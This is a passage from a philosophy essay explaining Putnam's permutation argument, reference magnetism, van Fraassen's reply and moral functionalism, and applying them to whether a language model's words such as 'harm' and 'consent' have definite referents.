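"The punch is a harm" is still true under P, because "the punch" now refers to the gift and "harm" now applies to it. "No harm is consensual" is true because the new extensions of "harm" and "consensual" share no members. "Every harm is worse than every consensual act" is true because the gift and the theft come before the vaccination and the punch in the new order. Adding a sentence such as "Gifts are not harms" doesn't correct the interpretation, because P reinterprets the words of that sentence too.

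This structure is rigid because the acts form a single line from worst to best. The permutation argument still works because it doesn't need a symmetry. A symmetry would leave every relation holding among the same items, but the permutation in the table changes which items the relations hold among. For example, "worse than" applies to the punch and the theft, in that order, before the permutation, and to the gift and the theft after it.

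*Free reinterpretation* reassigns the referents of all terms and relations together so that every sentence keeps its truth value. An internal symmetry is the special case in which every predicate keeps its extension.

Adding a relation increases the number of different interpretations, just as it increased the number of copies of the value network that six objects could form. If the only predicates were "harm" and "consensual", the 24 permutations of the four acts would yield six different interpretations. Adding "worse than" raises the number to 24, and "harm" has the wrong extension in 20 of them.

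In the airport example, "counts towards" and "overrides" kept their usual meanings, and the ambiguity arose because a second subject had the same structure. A free reinterpretation also changes what the relation words refer to, so it can rearrange the acts that the value terms are about without needing a second subject.

### Cats, cherries and possible worlds

One might object that a sentence's meaning includes the circumstances in which it would be true, as well as whether it is actually true. Putnam answers this objection in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), and *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) summarises his answer.

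Putnam starts with the sentence "A cat is on a mat" and defines two new words, "cat\*" and "mat\*". In any possible world where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat\*" refers to cherries and "mat\*" to trees. In a world where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, "cat\*" refers to cats and "mat\*" to mats. Both "A cat is on a mat" and "A cat\* is on a mat\*" are true in these worlds. In the remaining worlds, no cat is on a mat, so the original sentence is false, and Putnam chooses referents that make the new sentence false too. The two sentences are therefore true in exactly the same possible worlds, even though "cat\*" refers to cherries in our world, which has cats on mats and cherries on trees.

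The recipe also works for "Someone suffers a harm". In possible worlds where someone suffers a harm and someone receives a gift, "harm\*" refers to gifts and "suffers\*" to receiving. Where someone suffers a harm and nobody receives a gift, both words keep their usual referents. Where nobody suffers a harm, the words are given referents that make the sentence false. This method handles a single sentence. To cover a whole language, Putnam permutes the domain of each possible world separately.

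Abbott and Hauser point out that ordinary language contains mild versions of the effect Putnam describes. "Kim is taller than Sally" and "Sally is shorter than Kim" are true in the same circumstances, but their corresponding words differ in meaning. We can distinguish "taller" from "shorter" by using other sentences. This doesn't work for a permutation, because it reinterprets those sentences too and keeps their truth conditions the same.

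The philosopher Vann McGee replied that a name should keep its referent from one possible world to another. If we ask what would have happened had Ajax stayed indoors, we are still asking about the same cat. Permuting each world separately usually breaks this rule. Button explains that using one permutation for every world does not easily avoid the problem, because some things exist in one world and not in another. The rule is a real obstacle to reinterpreting names, but it restricts "harm" less directly, because that word already applies to different acts in different worlds.

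Putnam (1980) also gave a more general answer in *Models and Reality*. He argued that facts about what people *would* observe can't rule out an interpretation unless something has already settled how to interpret "would". The same answer comes up again in the dispute over causation.

*Models and Reality* relies mainly on a different result, the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. It concerns theories in first-order logic, which generalises about objects but not about properties. If such a theory has a countable vocabulary and can be true, it can be true in a domain with no more members than there are counting numbers. This is surprising in the case of set theory, which proves that there are more real numbers than counting numbers. Thoralf Skolem explained that the small domain does not contain the pairing of its "real numbers" with counting numbers that would show them to be countable. Putnam extended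 the point to the whole of science and argued that a countable interpretation could agree with every measurement that anyone will make. This argument changes the size of the domain, whereas a permutation keeps the domain and reassigns the referents within it. Some philosophers avoid the theorem by using second-order logic, which also generalises about properties, and by requiring its property variables to range over every set of objects in the domain. Button notes that this requirement does not block the permutation argument.

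### Just more theory

Putnam used the argument against a picture of language he called *metaphysical realism*. He took this picture to imply that our words have no definite referents, which he thought absurd. On this picture, the world consists of objects that mostly exist independently of our minds, our words correspond to these objects, and even a theory that passed every possible test might be false. Something then has to select one correspondence from the many that make the same sentences true.

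Putnam considered two kinds of constraint that might fix reference. Theoretical constraints require certain sentences to be true. Azzouni observes that they can do little by themselves to fix reference, and the proof shows why, since a permutation preserves the truth of every sentence. Operational constraints come from observation. If someone looks and sees a cow, "There is a cow in front of me" should be true. In *Realism and Reason* (1977), Putnam replied that an unintended interpretation can also meet this requirement, because it makes the same observation sentences true.

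Putnam conceded more in *Models and Reality*. He granted that words such as "red", "hard" and "touches" apply correctly to everything people can observe, and showed that interpretations could still differ about the rest. In the example of the four acts, fixing one case would likewise narrow the interpretations without settling the other cases. If somebody could rule out every permutation that moves the punch, perhaps by pointing at it, six permutations would remain. Two of them give "harm" its original extension, and the other four make it apply to the punch together with either the vaccination or the gift.

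Causation seems to offer a better constraint. Perhaps a word refers to whatever has the right causal connection with its use, as punches lead people to say "harm" and gifts generally don't. Putnam replied that a causal theory of reference is only more theory, and that how "causes" gets its referent is as puzzling as how "cat" does.

We can illustrate the reply by adding the sentence "'Harm' refers to the acts that cause people to say 'harm'" to the theory of the four acts. The domain now contains utterances as well as acts. The permutation still exchanges the punch with the gift, and it leaves the utterances where they are. If the punch caused somebody to say "harm", then under P the word "causes" relates the gift to that utterance. The word "refers" shifts in the same way and relates "harm" to the gift and the theft, so the added sentence is still true. Putnam held that the sentence could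 fix reference only if "causes" were already attached to one definite relation "with metaphysical glue".

David Lewis (1984) replied in *Putnam's Paradox* that this answer missed the point. On his view, a causal theorist requires an interpretation to assign to each word something that really has the right causal connection with it, not to make the causal theory true. Similarly, a will that needs two witnesses is valid only if two people were actually there to witness it, and including the sentence "Two witnesses were present" is not enough.

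Lewis is right about the logic. The theorem shows that no collection of sentences fixes reference. But the proof compares interpretations only by which sentences they make true, so it leaves open whether a requirement of another kind could fix reference. If the gift caused nobody to say "harm", for example, then P fails the causal requirement, whatever the word "causes" stands for under P.

Putnam would still ask why causation determines reference, when the permuted relation matches words with things just as systematically. He accused his opponents of hoping that the world will choose referents for us, and insisted that "the world does not pick models or interpret languages". A causal theorist can answer that reference simply consists in the causal relation, and that nobody has to choose it. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answer explains reference or refuses to explain it.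 Button began his book suspecting that "metaphysics longs for magic", but came to think he could justify only part of that charge.

The causal requirement also has limits, which Button sets out. It can't fix reference to things that cause nothing. If numbers exist but have no effects, a permutation can rearrange them and leave all physical objects alone. It is also notoriously hard to say which causal connections fix reference. Putnam mentions that textbooks may be the main cause of our beliefs about electrons, yet "electron" doesn't refer to textbooks. "Harm" raises the same difficulty, since many people first encounter the word in a warning rather than through an injury.

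### Natural properties as magnets

Lewis proposed to constrain interpretations by what they take our words to refer to. He held that natural properties, the ones that mark real divisions in the world, are more eligible than others to be referents. Other things being equal, an interpretation is better when it assigns more eligible referents. Philosophers now call this view *reference magnetism*, because natural properties seem to attract reference.

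Lewis asked what happens if theory alone fixes reference. New words often get their referents from descriptions in old words. He considered extending this to the whole language, so that an interpretation is correct if it makes our total theory true, and called this view *global descriptivism*. Putnam's argument shows that almost any consistent theory would then be true, because some interpretation would make it so. Lewis took it as obvious that a total theory could be false, so he concluded that global descriptivism was wrong and that something else must also constrain reference. Naturalness can do this because it is a feature of the referents, independent of what anyone says about them.

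In the example, magnetism counts against P because the punch and the theft really are similar in being harms, while the gift and the theft share no comparable similarity. A permutation of the whole world would usually group things with much less in common. The permuted referent of "cat", for example, might be what Button describes as a jumble of molecules scattered across space and time.

Button also gives reasons to doubt the view. Lewis supposed that there are just enough natural properties to describe the world completely without redundancy, but it is unclear what justifies this. Two separate sets of properties could each be enough for a complete description. It is also unclear what makes one property more natural than another, or how anyone would find out. Without answers, nothing guarantees that our best theory has a single most eligible interpretation.

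David Chalmers finds the idea of reference magnets interesting but sees little reason to accept its most radical versions, which hold that facts about the world fix reference largely independently of how a thinker's mind works. Interpreters of Lewis disagree about how large a role he meant naturalness to play. On one reading, people's conventions determine when whole sentences are true, and naturalness only breaks ties between ways of assigning referents to their words. In *Lewis on magnetism*, Wolfgang Schwarz calls that view unmotivated. He asks why the semantic values of individual words should be natural rather than, say, convenient for linguists, and argues that Lewis was concerned with Putnam's claim that our total theory can't be false.

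Magnetism requires no perception, pointing or naming, so if it works at all, it could help to fix the referents of a model's words as well as a person's. But it can't settle which of two natural subjects with the same structure the words refer to. Fog and strikes are not gerrymandered, so the airport remains a possible interpretation of the small value network. Once magnetism has excluded the unnatural interpretations, uniqueness depends on whether the world contains another natural domain with the same structure. A large and detailed network would make such a coincidence much less likely. The network also needs to be rigid, because otherwise a symmetry could exchange two natural properties even within the right domain.

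Structure might therefore contribute a great deal to fixing reference if naturalness settled what structure leaves open. This is a much weaker claim than saying that structure is sufficient by itself. For "harm", it also depends on whether moral properties are natural in the required sense, which is itself disputed.

### Speaking one's own language

Lewis accepts that something has to attach words to things. Bas van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, denies that speakers have this problem with their own language. He regards Putnam's reasoning as logically correct but thinks that it confuses being true with being true under some interpretation.

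He imagines a language with only one special word, "water", and a theory in that language that infinitely many things are water and infinitely many are not. If the world contains infinitely many things, some interpretation makes this theory true. But suppose that all water consists of finitely many molecules, and that every sample of water is a collection of them. The theory is then false, because "water" means water. For anybody who speaks the language, it doesn't matter that other interpretations would make the theory true.

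Van Fraassen presents Putnam with a dilemma. If we can't describe the things in the world, we can't specify any particular assignment of referents to words, including an unintended one. If we can describe them, we can tell the right assignments from the wrong ones. An assignment for our own language is wrong if it gives "cat" anything other than the set of cats.

He compares this with drawing a map grid on a sphere. Many grids exist mathematically, but on a perfectly uniform sphere we can't choose one, because we have no way to pick out a point as the North Pole. On the Earth we can, because we can identify places without the grid. Likewise, an assignment can exist without anyone being able to specify it.

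Van Fraassen calls "'Cat' denotes cats" a *pragmatic tautology* for English speakers. It isn't a necessary truth, because English could have developed so that "cat" denoted gnats, but nobody who uses the word can coherently deny it. Anyone who worries that some cats might lie outside the extension of "cat" is using the word for the very things it supposedly fails to denote. Putnam reaches a similar conclusion at the end of *Models and Reality*. He prefers the view that understanding a language consists in knowing how to verify its sentences, and on that view it is trivial that an interpretation which assigns the set of dogs to "cat" is unintended.

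This can look like an evasion, because it doesn't explain how "cat" came to denote cats. Van Fraassen replies that empirical science should explain how words acquire and keep their uses. If it could explain how each stage of a language grew from the stage before, no question would remain about how the language as a whole got its referents. He argues that Lewis refuted one answer, global descriptivism, to a question that nobody had to ask. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks the question is a good one, but van Fraassen at least shows that we can accept the permutation proof without having to ask it.

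His solution doesn't help anthropologists who have only recordings of an unfamiliar language. They can't settle what a word denotes by repeating it in quotation marks, and Putnam's argument shows that such limited evidence would leave them with many possible translations. Likewise, a Dutch speaker who asks whether the English word "cat" is a word for *katten* has to investigate how English speakers use it.

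Van Fraassen also imagines inanimate crystals on a distant planet that turn into speaking beings within days. They have no ancestors, no earlier behaviour and no history of coping with danger, but they sound exactly as if they were speaking German. He says the obvious first hypothesis would be that their language is German, though this might later be rejected.

A language model falls somewhere between a fellow speaker and the crystals. If we count its "harm" as our own word, then "'Harm' denotes harm" settles what the word refers to. If we instead treat its outputs as sentences in a language we still have to interpret, we are in the anthropologists' position. A model trained on human writing has a history that the crystals lack, and that history supports the ordinary translation. But if we treat the model as a speaker of our language, we have already answered much of the question of what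 its words refer to.

### People and models

The permutation argument applies to people as much as to models. We could rearrange the referents of all a model's words, and every sentence it accepts would keep its truth value. The same is true of every word a human being has ever used. If this showed that the model's words lack definite referents, and so that it doesn't really mean harm by "harm", it would show the same about the person making the argument.

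Putnam applied the problem to the human brain. Cognitive psychologists often compare the brain to a computer that calculates in an inner language, sometimes called *mentalese*. If the brain's understanding of this language consists only of a program for using it, and the program concerns only what happens inside the computer, then nothing in the program determines what the inner words refer to outside it. No human concept would then have a definite extension. Appealing to thoughts instead of words doesn't solve the problem, because an inner symbol for harm is as open to reinterpretation as the written word.

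The proof alone therefore shows no special defect in a model. To establish a difference, one has to name something besides the truth of sentences that fixes reference, and show that people have it and the model lacks it. The most obvious candidate is causal contact. People have been injured and have refused things, and they have seen others get injured and refuse. A model trained only on text is connected to such events through what people wrote about them. Whether this indirect connection is enough to fix reference depends on which causal chains preserve it. Other candidates are membership in a community of speakers and the ability to check descriptions against perception.

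Such differences can matter only if Lewis is right that a constraint on reference has to be met, not just stated. Someone who dismisses causation as "just more theory" has to dismiss perception too, because "perceives" is as easy to reinterpret as "causes", so they can't cite human perception to explain why people refer and models don't. Someone who accepts Lewis's reply for people has to allow that a model might meet the same constraints, without first requiring proof of what the model's word "causes" refers to.

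The argument also gives no reason to expect a model to behave badly. Reassigning the referents of a model's words changes nothing inside the model, so it produces the same sentences and takes the same actions, even in new cases. By contrast, a model that had confused consenting with signing a form would act wrongly when someone signed under threat.

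## Moral terms defined by their place in a network

Putnam's argument concerned a whole language in which no word yet had a settled referent. Relations are more likely to fix reference when only a few terms are new and people already understand the rest. By the time children ask why something is wrong, they usually know what "hit", "share" and "promise" mean. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue that ordinary words like these, together with how people reason about morality and act on it, are enough to define "right", "wrong" and the other moral terms.

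In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) model their view of the same name on a theory of the mind. According to that theory, "pain", for example, stands for whatever state plays the role of pain in our everyday understanding of one another. That role might include arising from injury and making people cry out. Similarly, an act is right if it has whatever property plays the role of rightness in *folk morality*, the largely unstated body of belief that people share about which acts are right, how to reason about them and how moral opinions affect behaviour.

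### Three kinds of clause

Jackson and Pettit divide folk morality into three kinds of clause. *Input clauses* connect ordinary descriptions of acts and outcomes with moral labels. *Internal role clauses* connect moral labels with one another. *Output clauses* connect people's moral beliefs with what they do.

| Kind of clause | Example | What it connects with a moral term |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Killing is typically wrong | A kind of act |
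| Internal role | What is best is always permissible | Another moral term |
| Output | People who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians | Conduct |

Only the internal clauses relate moral terms purely to one another, though they may need a few neutral words such as "option". They resemble the links in the six-term network, such as "consent counts towards permitted". Someone who had learned morality only from internal clauses would know that the best option is permissible, but not whether killing is good or bad, or whether people seek or avoid what they call wrong. Children learn all three kinds of clause. As Jackson and Pettit observe, parents point to examples of good and bad acts, show how to reason with the labels, and teach what behaviour should follow from a moral judgement.

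Jackson and Pettit's simplest argument for the view is that it explains how philosophers argue about ethical theories. According to classical utilitarianism, we ought always to do whatever produces the most happiness. Critics object that it sometimes permits punishing the innocent (an input clause), that it makes the best option compulsory, however demanding (an internal clause), and that nobody could live up to it (an output clause). Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians answered all these objections convincingly, the debate would be over, because utilitarianism would make true the clauses that give moral terms their meaning.

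Philosophers do argue in this way, but they may be treating the clauses as their best evidence about rightness rather than as a definition of it, just as doctors treat symptoms as evidence of a disease.

### The definition of "right"

Let M₁, …, Mₙ be all the moral terms, and let T(M₁, …, Mₙ) be the long sentence that joins all the clauses of folk morality. Jackson and Pettit replace each moral term with a variable, which gives the theory's Ramsey sentence. If "right" was in place i, they can then define it:

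$$y \text{ is right} \iff \exists x_1 \dots \exists x_n \, [\, y \text{ has } x_i \;\&\; T(x_1, \dots, x_n) \,].$$

In words, to be right is to have the property that fills the "right" place in folk morality.

Suppose folk morality held only that killing for fun is wrong, that nothing is both right and wrong, and that people tend to do what they believe is right. Then y is right if and only if there are properties x₁ and x₂ such that y has x₁, killing for fun has x₂, nothing has both, and people tend to do what they believe has x₁. This definition contains no moral words, so it isn't circular. Jackson and Pettit use this to explain why two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some way we can describe without moral words.

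We can't tell from the definition which property fills the place. It might be the property of producing the most happiness, or one that ethicists have yet to identify. The tiny theory is also far too weak to single out rightness, because being legal fills the place of "right" about as well as being right does.

### Colours and the permutation problem

Michael Smith raised what he called the permutation problem in *The Moral Problem* (1994), using colours as his main example. Lewis works through a similar difficulty in detail in *Naming the Colours* (1997). Red is the surface property that typically causes experiences of red, and an experience of red is the inner state that red things typically cause. Both statements are true, but they can't define both terms, because each relies on the other.

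The Ramsey method removes the circularity by stating that there is a property X and an experience Y such that things with X typically cause Y. But green and the experience of green also fit this description, as does every other colour paired with its experience. Naming more colours makes the problem worse, because a theory of n colours has as many solutions as there are ordered lists of n such pairs.

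Resemblances among colours only partly fix which colours our colour names refer to. Suppose there are just six colours, arranged in a circle of red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple, and each most resembles its two neighbours. If we ignore the resemblances, we can assign the six names to the six colours in 720 ways. Only 12 of these respect the resemblances, since we can turn the circle to any of six positions and either keep or reverse its direction.

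Lewis's remedy is to add to the theory whatever distinguishes each colour from the others, most simply by giving examples. In the circle of six, "Blood is red" reduces the 12 assignments to two, the correct one and one that swaps orange with purple and yellow with blue. "Leaves are green" doesn't help, because green is opposite red and has the same place in both. "The sky is blue" leaves only the correct assignment. Once we have identified a few colours, we can use resemblance to identify others, as when someone who knows red and yellow works out what orange is. But Lewis insists that such inferences "are useless by themselves".

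Real colours are less evenly arranged than this circle. The most vivid yellow, for instance, is lighter than the most vivid blue. A fuller description that included such differences might remove the internal symmetries without any examples, but that still wouldn't show that the description was about colours.

An example can still work after the learner has forgotten it. Lewis imagines asking what magenta is, being shown a crayon mark, and forgetting the lesson within a week. The learner can no longer describe magenta as the colour of that mark, but can still recognise magenta and name it when somebody points to it, and this ability is also an anchor.

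### The same problem for moral terms

Smith thought that moral terms might face the same problem, because people explain them largely by reference to one another. For example, suppose all we know about the words "required", "forbidden" and "optional" is that exactly one of them applies to each act, and that an act is required exactly when omitting it is forbidden.

A network of moral terms might contain two clauses. The first is that every act is exactly one of required, forbidden or optional, and the second is that an act is required exactly when omitting it is forbidden. Both clauses remain true if "required" and "forbidden" are swapped, since an act is also forbidden exactly when omitting it is required. We therefore can't tell from these clauses whether morality requires people to rescue a drowning child or forbids it.

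Another internal clause, that all the alternatives to a required option are forbidden, removes the symmetry. Exchanging "required" and "forbidden" makes this clause false when there are several alternatives, because nobody can be required to do all the alternatives to a forbidden option. The three terms now form a rigid structure. But chess, table manners and criminal codes also have required, forbidden and optional acts related in the same way, so the internal clauses don't show that the terms are about morality.

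### Too many candidates

The definition of "right" works properly only if exactly one list of properties satisfies folk morality. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, criticises Jackson for assuming this. Williamson argues that if folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that at least one list satisfies it, it may be weak enough for several to do so.

Some lists that satisfy the two symmetrical clauses about required and forbidden acts have the property of being required in first place, and others have the property of being forbidden there. As Jackson and Pettit write the definition, an act is "required" if it has the first property on *any* list that satisfies the theory. Rescuing the child and leaving it to drown would therefore both be "required". By the same reasoning, both would be "forbidden", even though the theory states that no act is both required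 and forbidden.

If we add to the definition that only one list may satisfy the theory, then no act is required or forbidden, because several lists satisfy it. Lewis originally accepted this kind of result, holding that a term with several candidate referents refers to nothing. Katherine Bedard proposed instead that such a term is indeterminate, so that a sentence containing it is true only if it is true for every candidate. Lewis later combined the two views. He held that reference is indeterminate if the candidates are much alike, as when they differ only about the exact boundary of red, but fails if they are very different, as being required and being forbidden are.

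Making folk morality more demanding carries the opposite risk, that nothing will meet its demands. J. L. Mackie argued that nothing does, and concluded that ordinary moral claims are false. Jackson and Pettit would rather relax the clauses. They suggest that a property may deserve the name "rightness" if it comes near enough to filling the role, much as physicists kept the word "atom" when they split the atom and gave up the idea that atoms were indivisible.

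Letting a candidate referent for "wrong" depart from some agreed verdicts is sensible, but it makes Williamson's problem worse. Suppose there are ten kinds of act, and people agree about which of seven are wrong but disagree about the other three. Then 2³ = 8 sets of acts fit the agreed verdicts, and "wrong" could refer to any of them. If a candidate may depart from at most one of the seven agreed verdicts, the number rises to 64.

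### What input and output clauses add

Input clauses solve much of the permutation problem. From "Killing is typically wrong" we can infer that "wrong" does not mean "required", just as "Blood is red" helps us work out which colour each colour word refers to. The clause about killing also excludes the rules of chess and most table manners, which don't mention killing. Criminal law remains a candidate because it forbids killing too, but most lies are legal, so a clause about telling the truth counts against it. Each such clause uses words whose referents we already know. If we didn't know what "killing" referred to, we would have to replace it with a variable as well, and Newman's objection would apply again.

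Output clauses also distinguish required acts from forbidden ones, and they don't need to mention particular kinds of act. People tend to do what they believe is required of them and avoid what they believe is forbidden. Philosophers disagree about how strong this connection is. Jackson and Pettit consider a demanding version, on which believing that an act is right entails wanting someone to do it. A critic might argue that no actual property has this effect on everyone who believes an act has it, and conclude that nothing is right. A weaker clause, on which people often do what they think they ought to, avoids this conclusion but is also true of law and etiquette.

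The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* illustrates a dispute about moral judgement with an imaginary people, the Membini, who call it "maalu" to run away in battle or eat donkey flesh, and who generally avoid doing what is maalu. An anthropologist can correctly say that eating donkey flesh is maalu without wanting to avoid it. Some philosophers think that anyone who calls killing wrong but doesn't care is likewise reporting other people's morality. Others think that such a person can make a genuine moral judgement.

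Either way, the anthropologist succeeds in talking about what the Membini call maalu. So an output clause may need to be true only of the community a speaker gets a word from, not of every speaker. A language model could learn from text that people avoid what they think is wrong without having that tendency itself. Whether it could then refer to wrongness depends on whether it can borrow the word from people who do have the tendency.

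### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised an influential objection to moral realists such as Richard Boyd, who wanted to explain the reference of "good" in much the same way as that of "water", by its causal connection with a property in the world. Visitors to Putnam's Twin Earth who learned that its "water" was a different liquid would conclude that the two planets had been using the same word for different things. Horgan and Timmons imagined a planet where moral terms have the same function as ours but a different property guides their use. They argued that visitors there would instead think that they and the inhabitants disagreed about what is good. According to *Good on Twin Earth* (2014), Simon Blackburn and Michael Smith gave roughly the same argument.

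Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets*, describes two communities of this kind. The citizens of Utilitas blame people who choose an option that produces less happiness than another would have. In Kantopia, people blame anyone who acts in a way they could not will as a general law. Both communities have a word for acts that they blame people for. A citizen of Kantopia uses it to condemn killing one innocent person to save many, and a citizen of Utilitas denies that it applies. Most people who hear this story feel that the two contradict each other. If they do, their words must refer to the same property.

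This leaves moral functionalists with a dilemma. If the contested input clauses are part of the meaning of "wrong", the two communities mean different things by it and don't contradict each other. If we leave those clauses out, the communities can share a meaning, but both properties then fill the role, as we would expect from Williamson's objection. The input clauses that solve the permutation problem therefore prevent the communities from disagreeing.

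Colour words don't raise this difficulty, even though people learn them from different examples. Lewis imagines that followers of Australian football know red as the colour of the stripe on one team's shirts, while rugby followers know it from other examples. The two groups never misunderstand each other when they talk about red things, and the best explanation is that they apply the word to the same things. In Utilitas and Kantopia, by contrast, people apply "wrong" to different acts, and may still do so when they agree about every other fact.

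Jackson and Pettit hope that such differences would disappear with enough reflection. On this view, moral terms get their meaning from *mature folk morality*, the theory that people would reach by reconciling their principles with their judgements about cases. They accept that if people would never converge, different groups may mean somewhat different things by "right", and some moral disputes would be merely verbal. They add that any theory of moral language must allow for this, since whether two people mean the same by a word is an empirical matter. Intending to mean what others mean is not enough, because "samenesses and differences underdetermine what the samenesses and differences hold between". The same point could be made about any purely relational account of meaning.

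Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, doubts that an imagined future theory can settle what people mean by moral terms now. Reflection might split people into groups with different moralities. If each of us already belongs to one of these groups, we can't tell which present disputes are genuine, because we don't know who belongs to which group. If we don't yet belong to any group, our moral terms are indeterminate on the questions that divide people most. People also disagree about what counts as good reflection, so they may not even share a procedure for reaching a mature morality.

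Smith has become less confident that people share one set of moral concepts. In *The Moral Problem*, he argued that philosophers with rival accounts must be mistaken about their own concepts. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) allows that everyday moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined.

### Moral kinds and moral magnets

The two communities could share a subject if both were talking about the same thing in the world, whatever they believed about it. *Good on Twin Earth* proposes that there are *moral kinds*, which resemble natural kinds such as water. People in the Middle Ages had many false beliefs about water but still referred to it. Likewise, people with very different moral beliefs could refer to the same moral kind and disagree about what belongs to it.

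On Robinson's account, a natural kind can anchor a word's reference because its members share a nature that doesn't depend on anybody's idea of it. A clear convention can do the same. Somebody who insists that Australian football forbids punching the ball is wrong, because the game has settled rules. "Sofa" has a looser anchor, so two people who disagree about whether a divan is a sofa may both be right by their own standards. "Marriage" is anchored more loosely still, because customs vary between cultures. Robinson sees no sufficient reason to think that moral terms are anchored as firmly as "water".

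Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson appeal instead to reference magnetism, the idea that some properties are easier to refer to than others. They want one theory to explain why the referents of moral terms seem so stable while those of many descriptive terms shift more easily. If a moral property is a strong magnet, speakers can refer to it even when they often misapply the word. Suppose the property that guides Kantopia is the strongest magnet in the area. Then the citizens of Utilitas refer to it too and are mistaken about which acts have it.

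This would explain the disagreement, but only if one of the candidates is a stronger magnet than the rest. If a property's strength depends on how directly we can define it in terms of physics, producing less happiness and breaking a Kantian rule are both weak magnets, and it would be a coincidence if the moral one were the strongest. If moral properties are magnets because they are morally important, that importance has to explain why words refer to them. Smith finds magnets tempting but does not commit himself to them. Dunaway and McPherson also offer people who dislike the metaphysics a way to explain why moral terms appear to have stable referents without assuming that they do.

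### Reference from practical role

Other philosophers start from the fact that people in both communities use the word to decide what to do and whom to blame. Perhaps this practical role is enough to fix what the word refers to.

The philosopher Matti Eklund uses the name *Referential Normativity* for the thesis that any two predicates with the same normative role must have the same referent. He argues that some realists, who believe that reality itself favours certain ways of acting, need this thesis to be true. Suppose another community used "right" exactly as we do in making decisions, but referred to a different property. These realists would want to ask which community's word matched the acts that reality favours. They couldn't do so by asking which acts are really *right*, because each community would answer using its own meaning of the word. If the thesis is true, there can be no such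 community, and the problem doesn't arise. Eklund does not say whether it is true.

Schroeter and Schroeter (2021), in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, acknowledge the appeal of the view that a moral term's practical role fixes what it refers to. If it were true, even human beings and intelligent spiders could disagree about what is right, provided they used their words in the same practical way. But Schroeter and Schroeter argue that practical role is not enough to fix reference. A realist's interpretation of "right" has to select one property that settles which acts are right in every possible situation. A word that guides action and emotion might instead only express an attitude, pick out different properties in different contexts, or stand for a property that nothing has.

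Schroeter and Schroeter also point out that an interpretation has to help explain how people think. We could not explain Theresa May's decisions as British prime minister if we took her word "Brexit" to refer to the number three, because she didn't use the word in a way that fits that referent. An interpretation of "right" that ignores how people sort acts as right or wrong risks being just as useless. They think a defender of Referential Normativity needs a general principle of interpretation that yields the desired result, not a special rule for moral words.

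According to Williams, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes best sense of how they act, given what they experience. Consistency with their behaviour isn't enough to select it, because Lewis showed how to turn any sensible interpretation into a strange one that fits the behaviour equally well. On the strange interpretation, the person has no opinions or wishes about anything beyond their immediate surroundings. Williams therefore adds that the correct interpretation is the one on which the person is as responsive as possible to good reasons.

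He illustrates this with someone who has seen 500 emeralds, all of them green. Something is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or blue and first observed later. All 500 emeralds are therefore grue as well as green, and one could consistently expect either pattern to continue. But the evidence gives good reason to expect that all emeralds are green and no good reason to expect that all are grue. Other things being equal, we should therefore interpret the person as believing that emeralds are green.

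The argument about wrongness works similarly. Suppose that judging an act to be W makes people blame whoever did it, unless there was an excuse, and that wrong acts are the ones that give good reason for blame. People's blame is then most reasonable if W refers to wrongness, so we should interpret them that way. Williams assumes for illustration that acts are wrong if they violate Kant's categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on principles we could will as universal laws. On that assumption, W refers to such violations in both communities, and the citizens of Utilitas often misapply it. A utilitarian could use the same argument to conclude that the people of Kantopia were mistaken.

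This answers the demand for a general principle, but it relies on facts about what deserves blame. Williams accepts that opponents may treat the result as a reason to reject his theory of interpretation. *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (Dogramaci 2021) criticises this way of securing moral disagreement, while also defending the common-sense view that some things are simply wrong, not just wrong for some people. Williams also assumes that a person's actions and experiences already represent the world. His theory therefore explains how the referents of further concepts depend on this connection to the world, not how relations among words could replace it. It would have little basis for assigning referents in a system that only related words to one another.

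### Disagreement without a shared meaning

All these replies accept that the two communities can disagree only if their words have the same referent. Robinson denies this, and argues that a dispute about euthanasia can be a counterexample. On one person's concept of right, human life is sacrosanct, while on the other's, autonomy and the relief of suffering take priority. Both may be speaking truly by their own concepts, yet they are plainly in conflict. Robinson calls this a *quasi-disagreement*. In other cases there may be no such conflict. If one person finds Vegemite delicious and another doesn't, they may have nothing to argue about, and two people who differ over whether football allows players to punch the ball may be thinking of Australian football and soccer.

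The conflict might be about which concept to use, since much can depend on that choice. *Verbal Disputes* notes that questions about what counts as "marriage" or "murder" may in a sense be verbal, but the answers can seriously affect people's lives. In another reply, J. L. Dowell argues that our reactions to Moral Twin Earth are weak evidence about reference, because the story concerns words in a language we don't speak.

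If Robinson is right, Moral Twin Earth does not refute moral functionalism, since people can conflict without meaning the same thing by their moral terms. But then, if a person and a language model appeared to disagree about whether an act is wrong, we could not infer from this that they were using "wrong" for the same property. Anyone who gives the model instructions in moral terms would still have to find out which acts the model's terms apply to.

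### Harm and consent

Philosophers call "right", "wrong" and "good" *thin* terms because these words evaluate acts but describe very little about them. "Cruel" and "brave" are *thick* because they do both. "Harm" and "consent" also describe a good deal, whether or not they count as thick, and both have moral roles. Harm usually counts against an act, and consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible.

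The descriptive content rules out many candidate referents. Citizens of Utilitas and Kantopia can agree that a broken leg is a harm and a welcome gift is not, even if they disagree about when it is wrong to break someone's leg.

The effect is easier to measure with "consent". Suppose that cases differ only in whether someone signals agreement, whether they understand what they are agreeing to, and whether they are free from threats. These three factors give eight kinds of case, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide them into consent and its absence. Suppose also that nobody consents without signalling agreement, that free and informed agreement is consent, and that uninformed agreement under threat is not. Only four divisions then remain. They differ on whether informed agreement under threat is consent, and on whether free agreement without understanding is. A clause settling each question would leave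 one division.

"Wrong" is much harder to narrow in this way. Utilitas and Kantopia will still disagree about whether killing one innocent person to save many is wrong, however much detail we add to the description.

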